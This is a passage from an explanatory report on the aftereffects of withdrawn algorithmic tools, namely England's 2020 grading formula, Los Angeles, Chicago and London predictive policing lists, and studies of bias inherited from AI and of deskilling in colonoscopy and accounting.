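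This is stronger evidence than the Bangladeshi teachers' answers because the staff described specific changes and gave the expected adjustment as a reason for some of them. It does not show how common such changes were, since the interviewees had volunteered through an earlier survey. Holmes and colleagues also found that not many interviewees said explicitly that their school had matched its past results almost exactly. Most described grades somewhat higher than in previous years.

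Schools might also have looked at past results without the formula. Ofqual's guidance mentioned them as something schools could consider, and a regulator relying on teachers' grades alone might well have given the same advice.

A pupil whose school had graded cautiously had few ways to raise their grade. The guidance allowed schools to take different approaches, so a school could not challenge its own grades on the grounds that another school had been more lenient. Pupils could sit the exam in the autumn.

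### Bias in the teachers' grades

Teachers can favour some pupils over others whether or not they expect a formula to adjust their grades, so unfairness in the revised grades does not alone show that the algorithm influenced them. Stratton and colleagues, who also worked with Ofqual, compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019 to see whether characteristics such as sex, type of school and local deprivation had become better predictors of a pupil's grade. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but most of these relationships had hardly changed. Once earlier attainment was taken into account, pupil and school characteristics together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in A-level grades.

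In *Reshuffling University Access*, the economist Keitaro Ninomiya compared pupils on the same courses and found that in 2020 teachers gave higher grades to girls, white pupils, pupils whose parents had better-paid jobs, and pupils who were academically better prepared. Fee-paying schools also raised their grades more than state schools did.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a real advantage can still account for little of the total variation among hundreds of thousands of grades. Stratton and colleagues also found a slightly larger increase at fee-paying schools and a possible small bias in favour of girls. But neither study can compare pupils' teacher grades with the exam results they would have got that summer, because there were no exams.

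### What comparison would separate the effects?

An experiment could give comparable groups of teachers the same pupils' work to grade. One group would only give grades, a second would also rank the pupils without ties, a third would give grades expecting a formula to adjust them, and a fourth would do both. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of ranking, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of expecting a formula. If the pupils had also taken a real exam, comparing their results with the first group's grades would show the effect of replacing exams with teachers' judgement.

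England came close to a partial natural experiment in 2020, when some qualifications required only a grade and others only a ranking. But these were mostly vocational courses, which rely much more on coursework than A-levels do, so any difference in the grades could have other causes.

Schools' drafts of the grades would be more useful. Many departments drafted grades that managers then revised, and comparing the two versions would show how much the school changed the grades, though not always why. If the 2020 work still exists, researchers could also ask teachers to grade a sample of it again, without a ranking and without seeing the earlier grades.

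### Higher grades and university places

Grades rose a lot after the reversal, but the algorithm can account for little of the rise. Ofqual's *Teacher judgements in 2021* (2021) attributes it to the task that teachers had in 2020. They generally predicted what each pupil could achieve on a good day. Some pupils have a bad day in a real exam, but nobody could know in advance which ones, and teachers thought it unfair to mark anyone down on a guess. The algorithm would have removed most of the resulting increase, but because it was withdrawn, the increase stayed in the revised grades.

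By Ninomiya's figures, the share of grades at A or A* was about 12 percentage points higher in 2020 than in 2019. British universities make most of their offers before the exams, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades. Far more applicants than usual met their conditions in 2020, and the universities had to take them. Intake grew most on the most selective courses, and almost doubled on some of them.

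Applicants from schools that graded leniently were more likely to get into their first-choice university than those from stricter schools. A cautious school could therefore have done lasting harm by lowering a pupil's grade to fit past results, because the pupil might have missed an offer that a similar pupil elsewhere obtained. Ninomiya's data do not show why a school was strict, so they cannot be used to identify such pupils. He also found that the higher grades did little to help disadvantaged students get into selective universities.

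### Teacher grading in 2021 and the return of exams

The government cancelled exams again in 2021, and teachers' grades again decided the results. This time teachers judged how well pupils had performed on the content they had studied, rather than predicting an exam result. Ofqual explains that outsiders could check the evidence teachers used. Ofqual mentions neither a ranking nor a statistical adjustment in its account of the new task.

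Top grades rose further in 2021, to about 20 percentage points above 2019. Ninomiya found that most schools were about as generous as in 2020, but that those with stricter standards in 2020 relaxed them. Some schools may have held back in 2020 to avoid the formula. Strict schools may also have seen that others were more generous and not wanted their pupils to lose out again, which is closer to Ninomiya's explanation. The change in the task and the disruption to teaching make it harder still to attribute the difference to the formula.

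Exams returned in 2022, with more lenient grade boundaries than usual. Ofqual's *Ensuring the resilience of the qualifications system* (2023) describes the exams of 2022 and 2023 as a return to pre-pandemic arrangements. Ofqual now advises teachers to judge standards by papers from 2019 and earlier or from 2023 onwards, and to disregard the grade boundaries from the years between. The higher grades therefore did not become a permanent standard, although students kept the grades they had received.

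### Keeping pupils' work in case exams are cancelled

The crisis left schools with a lasting new routine for preparing for cancelled exams. Ofqual's *Decisions* (2023) records that it and the Department for Education adopted long-term arrangements for any future cancellation. Under Ofqual's *Guidance on collecting evidence of student performance to ensure resilience* (2025), schools should have pupils sit mock exams in exam-like conditions and keep the papers, though one set is normally enough. Where possible, teachers should tell pupils that the results could count towards their final grades if exams did not go ahead.

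The guidance says teacher-assessed grades could replace exams and does not mention ranking pupils. Teachers could not determine final grades until Ofqual had issued specific instructions, so the guidance does not rule out a statistical adjustment. Ofqual (2026) was still presenting the arrangements to exams staff in January 2026.

These rules are a response to the cancelled exams. England would have needed them even if Ofqual had never used a formula, because teachers in 2020 sometimes lacked the evidence they were supposed to grade from. One teacher told Holmes and colleagues that her school had returned pupils' books and mock papers when it expected to close, and so had little to look at when grading them. But the rules would also make it easier to withdraw an algorithm properly. If schools had kept the papers, someone could have regraded the work in August 2020 without the ranking.

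### What the 2020 data could still reveal

The episode also produced what Stratton and colleagues call the largest dataset on teachers' grading in the UK. They used a preliminary version of GRADE (Grading and Admissions Data for England), which combines records from Ofqual and the Department for Education. The two bodies planned to open GRADE to independent researchers. Ninomiya has since used administrative records on grades and university applications in a secure Office for National Statistics facility.

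With data of this kind, researchers could estimate how many schools had fitted their grades to the formula by comparing the grades each school submitted in 2020 with its average results over the previous three years. If many schools had adjusted their grades to avoid a correction, an unusually large number would match their past results almost exactly, and that number should fall in 2021. Some schools would match by chance or because they had followed the guidance, so the count would not measure the formula's effect precisely. But the comparison would cover thousands of schools, whereas the existing evidence comes from 54 interviews in England and 14 teachers in Bangladesh.

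## What did police keep after dropping predictive tools?

Unlike the A-level formula, which ran once, predictive policing tools ran every day for years. The patrols they directed added to crime records that analysts kept using after the tools were gone. Some of these tools predict places, while others score named people. Those scores can stay in a file after a forecast for a place would have expired, just as suspicions stayed on the Dutch tax fraud list.

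Los Angeles used both kinds. PredPol predicted only places, while Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) marked out zones and ranked people. The fullest account of both is the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The commission, a civilian body that oversees the police, ordered the review in August 2018.

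### How PredPol and LASER chose places

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using PredPol in 2011. The software analysed ten years of data on the type, place, date and time of crimes, and used no data about individual people. For each 12-hour period, it mapped the 500-by-500-foot boxes it rated as highest risk. Officers not busy with calls were supposed to go to these boxes and be seen there. The department used the forecasts only for vehicle theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles.

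LASER started the same year in one area, Newton, and had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by 2018. Its zones relied more on human judgement. Analysts mapped past violent and gun-related crime, drew a box around the densest clusters and asked the area's commander to approve it. Each zone lasted at least nine months, and there were 40 in December 2018. Officers then picked out "anchor points", such as a liquor store or a car park, that they thought were connected to the crimes.

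PredPol's best evidence came from a trial in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent in England. In Los Angeles, crime was almost twice as likely in the locations the software chose as in those the department's analysts chose. Patrols that followed the software reduced expected crime by 7.4 percent, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. According to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*, graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist there and a co-founder of PredPol, had evaluated his own product.

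The inspector general tried to measure PredPol's effect on crime but gave up because two systems for counting the time officers spent in its boxes gave very different totals. The first recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area in 2018, and the second recorded 901. For Harbor, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373.

LASER's results were no clearer. Justice & Security Strategies, the consulting firm that helped design it, credited LASER with cutting Newton's homicides from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and by 4 percent outside them. Three zones included a police building, so cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the police time LASER recorded in 2018.

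### How LASER ranked people

LASER's other half, the Chronic Offender Program, gave people points. The department changed two of the rules in 2017.

| Criterion | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Being on parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in the last two years |
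| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

Each area was meant to list the 12 people with the highest totals. Analysts then used Palantir, a platform that searches many police databases at once, to make a bulletin on each person with their photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. The approved template stated that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop, but not every area used this template. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

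The last row of the table let police attention raise a person's rank. Staff said a "quality" contact meant a street interview about an incident involving a gun, but no written rule defined the term. Some people on the list had between 20 and 45 such contacts.

In practice, the points often didn't decide who was listed. The database listed 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018, and 112 of them had no points. Two of the eight areas the inspector general visited did not use the points, and five took informal suggestions from officers. Of the 255 people with a detailed score, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violence.

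Whether people knew they were on the list depended on where they lived, because only four of the eight areas sent them letters saying that the police had noticed their repeated arrests.

The direct effects on many people seem to have been small. Officers looking for someone on the list failed to find them about 70 percent of the time, and only one complaint and one use of force could be connected to the list. But staff often did not record whether a stop or arrest was related to LASER, so these figures may be too low.

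The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that campaigns for "abolition of the police state", gives a much harsher account in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*. It says that nearly half of the people targeted were Black and that a fifth had no previous arrests or police contact. It also says that police killed six men and boys, all Black or Latino, in or around LASER zones in six months of 2016.

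The review found that Black people made up 31 percent of those actively on the list, close to their 34 percent share of people arrested for serious violent crime. It did not look up the race of the 403 people marked inactive, so the Coalition's figure could be right for the whole list, but only if more than half of those 403 were Black. The killings do not contradict the review either, because its check on the use of force covered only people on the list, not everyone in a zone. The killings happened near a zone, but this does not establish that LASER had sent the officers there.

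### Why the department dropped them

The department stopped issuing LASER's offender lists in August 2018, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The inspector general's review came out that month, and on 10 April the police chief, Michel Moore, and other leaders ended the whole programme. A spokesman said the data had been "inconsistent".

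At the commission the day before, Moore gave up the bulletins and the term "anchor points", which he thought undermined residents' dignity, Courthouse News reports. Officers would go back to keeping track of people on parole or recently out of jail. But he still wanted to analyse hotspots in some form, and asked, "If not this, then what?" When one commissioner asked why he could not at least suspend the place-based tools until someone had evaluated them, Moore replied that losing PredPol completely would put officers at a disadvantage.

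PredPol lasted another year. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore ended its use immediately, citing the city's financial crisis in the pandemic. Hamid Khan of the Coalition credited his group's campaign instead.

The department's explanation is a little odd, because PredPol was supplying the software for free in 2019. But the memo also mentioned a freeze on new contracts, and the free arrangement may have been about to end. A department that drops a tool to save money has not accepted that anything was wrong with the method, so it has little reason to check whether it uses the same method elsewhere.

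### What the replacement kept

The department launched a new framework, Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing, in the same month that it dropped PredPol. The official guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), describes how the framework was supposed to work. LAPD officers wrote the guide, and much of it has a counterpart in the earlier programmes.

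| | LASER and PredPol | The framework launched in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Zones with dense violent or gun crime, and PredPol's boxes | Neighborhood Engagement Areas, where crime has risen over the past year |
| People | Up to 12 or more "chronic offenders" per area, ranked by points | People on parole, probation or similar supervision for selected offences |
| Documents for officers | Bulletins on people who were not wanted | "Mission packets" with wanted suspects, recent crimes and stolen vehicles |
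| Staff | Crime Intelligence Detail in each area | The same unit, merged with the area's crime analysts |
| Software | Palantir, mapping software and PredPol | Palantir and mapping software |
| Police time | Location tracking of patrol cars | Location tracking of officers |

The list of people changed the most. The guide has no points and no fixed number of names, so an officer who records a street interview no longer moves anyone up a ranking. A mission packet covers people the police already want to arrest, whereas a chronic offender bulletin stated that its subject was not wanted.

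But the new approach to people was broader in one way. LASER was supposed to focus on violence and guns, and after the review began, the department proposed limiting any new list to people with a history of serious violence. The guide also covers property crime. If car thefts rise in an area, for example, it recommends finding residents with past convictions for car theft and doing parole or probation checks on them. These checks have a firmer legal basis than LASER's visits did, but a person can still be checked because of what others nearby have been doing.

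The method for targeting places changed less. Analysts still map clusters of crime, commanders still assign officers to them, and software still records how long the officers stay. The guide also keeps "algorithm-generated density maps for property crimes". It limits analysts looking for trends to four kinds of data but lists five, the last being "any other necessary elements", such as information about suspects.

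The framework had a wider reach than LASER, since all 21 areas were to have a merged intelligence unit. These units were to review street-interview cards daily and could also search Palantir and CalGangs, a database of alleged gang members.

Much of this did not come from LASER or PredPol. The department had used its crime-mapping system for over a decade by then, and had introduced Compstat, regular meetings where commanders answer for their crime figures, in 2003. Police can also send officers to hotspots without forecasting software. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that crime is not randomly distributed.

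The intelligence units are a better candidate for something the police kept. These small teams of officers and analysts ran LASER in each area, according to *Operation LASER*, a page in Architecture of Surveillance's online guide, which supports the Coalition's case. When the programme ended, the department kept the teams and expanded their role. It also kept using Palantir, because LASER was only one of its uses.

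### Reform or a new name?

The department presents the framework as a response to criticism and wants officers to solve problems with residents. The guide's examples are often mundane. For graffiti in a dark alley, it suggests street lights, cameras and a different exit from a nearby skate park. Commanders are supposed to answer for public trust as well as crime at Compstat meetings, and the department planned to measure trust through surveys and focus groups.

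The Coalition regards the data-informed community-focused policing framework as LASER under another name. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing* describes the language of partnership as a way for police to gather more information about residents and keep money that could go to other services. It also says police still use the framework, but the page is undated.

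Some of the Coalition's evidence comes from the department's own files. In 2021 and 2022, it filed public records requests seeking maps and plans for the engagement areas. Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas* recounts that one area was a supermarket on Sunset Boulevard, where a local organiser photographed a mobile police station. An internal guide from 2020 described these areas as "Neighborhoods experiencing crime and low community engagement."

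These documents show that the department continued to pick particular places for extra policing. They are weaker evidence that it picked them the way LASER did. Most of LASER's anchor points were also businesses, but a supermarket could attract police attention under almost any approach to theft. A better test would be to map the 40 LASER zones from 2018 and the later engagement areas together. If they overlapped much more than crime figures alone would predict, the old boundaries probably influenced the new ones.

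The department and the Coalition also disagree about what would count as ending the programme. The department considers LASER to have ended when it removed the ranking, the bulletins and the zones. The Coalition believes the harm lies in using data to decide whom and where to police, and that all of this continued. Their accounts mostly agree on what physically remained.

Outsiders now have less data to check patrol zones against. The guide had pointed out that anyone could download and analyse the department's crime records. In June 2026, SpotCrime (2026) complained that the department had removed block-level locations from its public data while moving to a new records system. SpotCrime has a commercial interest because it makes crime maps and alerts, but without those locations nobody outside the department can compare a patrol zone of a few blocks with the crime reported in it.

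The department also collects data that neither programme created, including scans of vehicle number plates. In July 2026 the LAPD let a contract with Flock Safety, a supplier of plate readers, expire. Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer wanted more protection for the information Flock collects. Talks over terms were continuing, so the department had not decided to give up plate readers.

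### How past patrols can bias later records

An analyst using police records can reproduce a withdrawn tool's choices without knowing about the tool. Suppose two districts each have 100 incidents a month. Patrols concentrate in the first, where police record 60 percent of incidents, compared with 30 percent in the second. After a year, police have recorded 720 incidents in the first district and 360 in the second, although 1,200 took place in each.

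An analyst using a paper map instead of an algorithm would still send patrols to the first district. Those patrols would keep its recording rate high, so next year's map would look much the same. Dividing each district's recorded total by its recording rate (720 ÷ 0.6 and 360 ÷ 0.3) would give the correct figure of 1,200 for both, but police rarely know those rates.

PredPol's developers reply that the software forecasts crimes that victims report, which depend much less on where officers are. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that victims in both districts report 50 of the 100 monthly incidents regardless of patrols, and that police record 60 percent of the remaining 50 in one district and 30 percent in the other.

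| | First district, recorded in a year | Second district, recorded in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All records depend on patrols | 720 | 360 |
| Victims report half of the incidents | 960 | 780 |

The first district now appears to have 23 percent more crime instead of twice as much. The bias is much smaller, but it would still put the first district at the top of a ranking.

The reply is fairly strong for PredPol in Los Angeles. People whose cars are stolen usually have to tell the police before they can claim on their insurance. Hackman and colleagues also describe residents as the source of the department's crime reports, and the police received over a million calls for service in 2018. The software's patrols also had little opportunity to discover crime. Officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute.

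The reply is weaker for LASER. The team chose its first target areas using arrests as well as gun-related crimes, according to *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, a summary by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funded the programme. Police decide whom to arrest and whom to stop for the interviews that earned people points.

The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, argues that crime reports, too, partly reflect a police department's priorities. For instance, police may make many drug arrests around public housing while ignoring drug use on college campuses. It cites research by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford on police forces that used predictive programs and had a history of civil rights problems.

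Victims' reports can be uneven too. People who distrust the police may not call them, and the LAPD's guide acknowledges that distrust is more common among ethnic minorities. This could bias the records in the opposite direction, making a heavily policed neighbourhood look safer than it is. The overall bias could be in either direction, depending on the crime and the place.

PredPol's defenders can also cite a second study of the Los Angeles trial, which found no significant difference in the share of arrests involving minorities between patrols that followed the software and patrols planned by the department's analysts. But the analysts also used past crime records, so any bias in those records would have affected both groups of patrols, and the study would not have detected it.

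A later investigation by The Markup (2021) concluded that PredPol's forecasts did perpetuate bias. It had extensive evidence on where the predictions fell, but very little on how officers responded to them. Only one of the 38 police agencies it analysed supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted areas, and that agency's data were sparse.

PredPol used ten years of records, so a Los Angeles analyst who did the same in 2026 would still be using some from when PredPol and LASER were running. Nobody has measured how much the patrols of those years changed the records. The short visits under PredPol suggest that its effect was small. Patrols in LASER's zones had more opportunity to change what police recorded there, because the zones stayed in the same place for months.

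### What happened to PredPol's data and technology

PredPol's old forecasts remained online after Los Angeles police stopped using the software. On 31 January 2021, nine months after the department dropped it, The Markup followed a link on the LAPD's website to an unprotected cloud storage folder containing 7.4 million predictions made for the LAPD and dozens of other departments. The predictions were about places, so they did not label anyone. The analysis of bias would hardly have been possible without them.

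LASER's records, by contrast, were incomplete. The department had no rule about how long to keep the bulletins, and the inspector general received no bulletins for 42 of the 101 people chosen for a closer look. The database did not record when a person became active or inactive. The department may therefore be unable to tell people whether they were on the list, or for how long, even if it is willing to.

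PredPol meanwhile changed its name to Geolitica. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, the company also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing", and started presenting its product as a tool for holding police accountable. The Coalition also quotes emails in which the law professor Andrew Ferguson suggested such a change of emphasis to the LAPD and to a PredPol competitor. He told the competitor that its product could stay the same but be "pitched differently".

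In 2023 SoundThinking acquired Geolitica's technology. SoundThinking was previously called ShotSpotter, after its gunshot detection system, and already sold its own patrol-planning software. A city that cancels a product can therefore end up with the same technology under a different name, from a supplier it already uses. The sale does not mean that Los Angeles resumed using the technology.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

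Chicago's police scored far more people than LASER did. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the Strategic Subject List to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. An early version identified people who had been arrested with someone who was later killed. Later versions gave scores of up to 500, based on factors such as age at latest arrest, arrests for violence or weapons, and how often the person had been shot or assaulted. In 2017 the city published the scores, without names, in a file covering nearly 400,000 people.

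Officers could look up the scores, and commanders used them to choose people for home visits, where police warned them about the risk and offered help. Only a small fraction of people with a score got a visit. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied a 2013 pilot that listed 426 people. Those people were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that detectives had used the list to find suspects, which was not its stated purpose.

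The department shut the programme down in November 2019. Two months later, the city's Office of Inspector General reported that the scores had been unreliable and could count an arrest against someone who was never convicted. It also criticised weak controls over who could see the scores, inside the department and in other agencies. This would make it hard to establish who still had copies after the shutdown. An arrest that followed from a score would also stay on the person's record, with nothing to show that the score had led to it.

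### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It listed people the police believed were in gangs and gave each a score and a red, amber or green rating for the harm they might do. The score drew on past offences and police intelligence. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that the list held about 3,800 people, more than three quarters of them Black, and that police shared it with bodies such as councils, housing associations and schools.

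That sharing put the information beyond the police's control. In 2017 Newham Council in east London emailed an unredacted version naming 203 people to 44 recipients, and members of rival gangs later obtained photographs of it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, fined the council £145,000 but could not establish that the leak had caused any of the violence that followed in the area.

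The same regulator had already investigated the police, and in November 2018 it ordered them to make the matrix comply with data protection law. It found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of crime from offenders. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the matrix, and continued to monitor them although they no longer met the criteria. In 2022 the police settled a legal challenge and accepted that they had operated the matrix unlawfully. They stopped using it in 2024.

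The informal lists are the clearest example of what these police tools left behind, even though they date from before the matrix closed. Local officers kept acting on the label the matrix had created after the official record had changed. An order to delete the central database would not have removed those lists unless someone had first gone to the boroughs and found them.

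## What do staff carry over once the tool is gone?

The informal gang lists that some London boroughs kept were written down, so a regulator could find them. A tool can also change how staff judge cases, which a search of the files would miss. Staff may repeat the tool's mistakes in their own decisions. They may lose the ability to do the task unaided, which researchers call deskilling, or keep it but still expect the tool's output.

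The problems staff carry over need different repairs. Suppose a benefits office withdraws a fraud score that wrongly flagged people with irregular pay. An officer who has come to distrust irregular pay needs to learn that it was not a sign of fraud. An officer who can no longer work out someone's income from payslips needs training. An officer who leaves files pending because the form still has a box for the score needs a new form.

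### Copying the tool's errors

Research on copied errors starts with three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They judged whether dark or light cells were in the majority in images of tissue, each made up of 2,500 cells. Some participants saw a supposed AI system's recommendation above each image. In the first two experiments, the recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 images but wrong for the ten in which 40 percent of the cells were dark. People working without the AI seldom misjudged those ten, so a higher error rate among those who saw its recommendations would suggest that it had influenced them.

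The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed bad advice from the AI while they could see it. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten misleading images, compared with 0.69 for students without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

The other two experiments took the advice away. In one, 199 people recruited online judged 60 images and then another 25, this time without any help. In the other, 197 people judged 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, and half of the people started with the AI while the other half started without it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later ran a similar test with 243 people, some of whom never had the AI's help. The table gives the share of misleading images that each group got wrong.

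| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| | AI with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| | Alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

In the experiments that included a group who always worked alone, people who had used the AI without a warning made about four times as many of these errors as that group after the researchers switched the AI off. The gap was about half a standard deviation in the experiment with 199 people. People who started out working alone made as many errors as anyone else once the AI began advising them.

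Participants also seem to have learned a rule from the AI and applied it to new cases. The unaided phases included five images split evenly between dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never given advice on. In the experiment with 199 people, those who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for the others (a difference of 0.37 standard deviations). In the experiment with 197 people, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65 (a difference of 0.61 standard deviations).

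These results are solid but cover a very short period. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, and the whole 2026 version took about 13 minutes. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but their experiments cannot show whether it would last until the next morning. They consider two explanations. People may need time to go back to looking carefully, in which case the errors should soon fade, or they may have learned a false rule, which could last longer. The results for the evenly split images favour the second explanation.

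A little evidence comes from other tasks. Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased in several kinds of task. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who found that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

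### Do warnings help?

The 2026 experiments mainly tested warnings. In one, Vicente and Matute split 175 students into three groups. They told the first that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, the second that 80 percent were correct, and the third nothing about its accuracy. Once the students no longer had the AI, the groups misclassified 7, 13 and 19 percent of the misleading images, respectively. The error rates were in the expected order, but the differences were not statistically significant.

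A general warning that AI can be biased worked better in an experiment with 198 people, where the warned group made about half as many errors overall as the unwarned group. The results of the experiment with 243 people were less clear. After the AI was turned off, the warned group's error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used it, so Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people. But the rate did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's either, so the size of any protection is uncertain.

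All of these warnings came before people started using the AI. An agency that has just withdrawn a tool can only warn its staff after they have used it, and Vicente and Matute did not test warnings given at that point.

### Detecting polyps without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

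*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors there then worked with or without the software depending on the date, as part of a randomised trial. The paper compares 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

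The share of unaided examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and searched less attentively without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when AI was on. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things also changed between them.

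A heavier workload is the most serious alternative explanation. The centres did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without the new software. The researchers did not adjust for workload, and they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

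The examinations done with AI partly support this explanation. Doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3 percent of them, also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A busier clinic could have lowered both rates, but so could a general decline in attention among doctors who used AI on some days, so the figures do not establish the cause.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall in detection. The fall was largest at the centres where detection had been highest, as one would expect if luck had raised their earlier figures. Osmani doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

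In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may focus more on something else, such as making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel lining. They recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI off to maintain their unaided skills. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

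### What happened after the software was removed in Norway

The Polish centres were still using AI on other days, so their results show how people work alongside a tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers the period after removal. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

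| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after removal than before it had the software. Six of the doctors found polyps less often, five more often and two about as often as before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, and that such an effect could disappear some time after a hospital removes the software.

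This is the most relevant evidence against lasting deskilling, but it is imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a detection rate of about 23 to 31 percent after removal. A fall from 28 to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average almost two years after their first examination in the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

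Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though growing experience could again have masked a decline. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

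### An accounting department without its software

Software that does a whole task leaves staff with much less practice than colonoscopy software, which helps a doctor who still does the examination. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes AccComp, the paper's name for a Finnish IT company of almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software did most of the company's accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over several years, leaving its accountants very little to do by hand.

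In 2015 the company decided to replace this software and its general accounting system with a single new system. The new system did not automate fixed assets by default, so staff had to calculate depreciation themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. They found they had lost some of the expertise this required. They were unsure of the procedures and thought mistakes were likely, a serious worry because accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports.

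To recover the skill, staff had to relearn the complicated manual procedures while doing the work. The company could also have modified the new system to automate some of those procedures, which would have reduced the workload without restoring the skill.

The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people at the company and at the firm that sold the old software. Only three of the 13 employees in the first round mentioned that software, and two of them handled fixed assets. They strongly disliked the extra manual work, which may have biased their account. The study's evidence of disruption is convincing, but it cannot measure how much skill was lost because nobody had tested the employees' skills before the software arrived.

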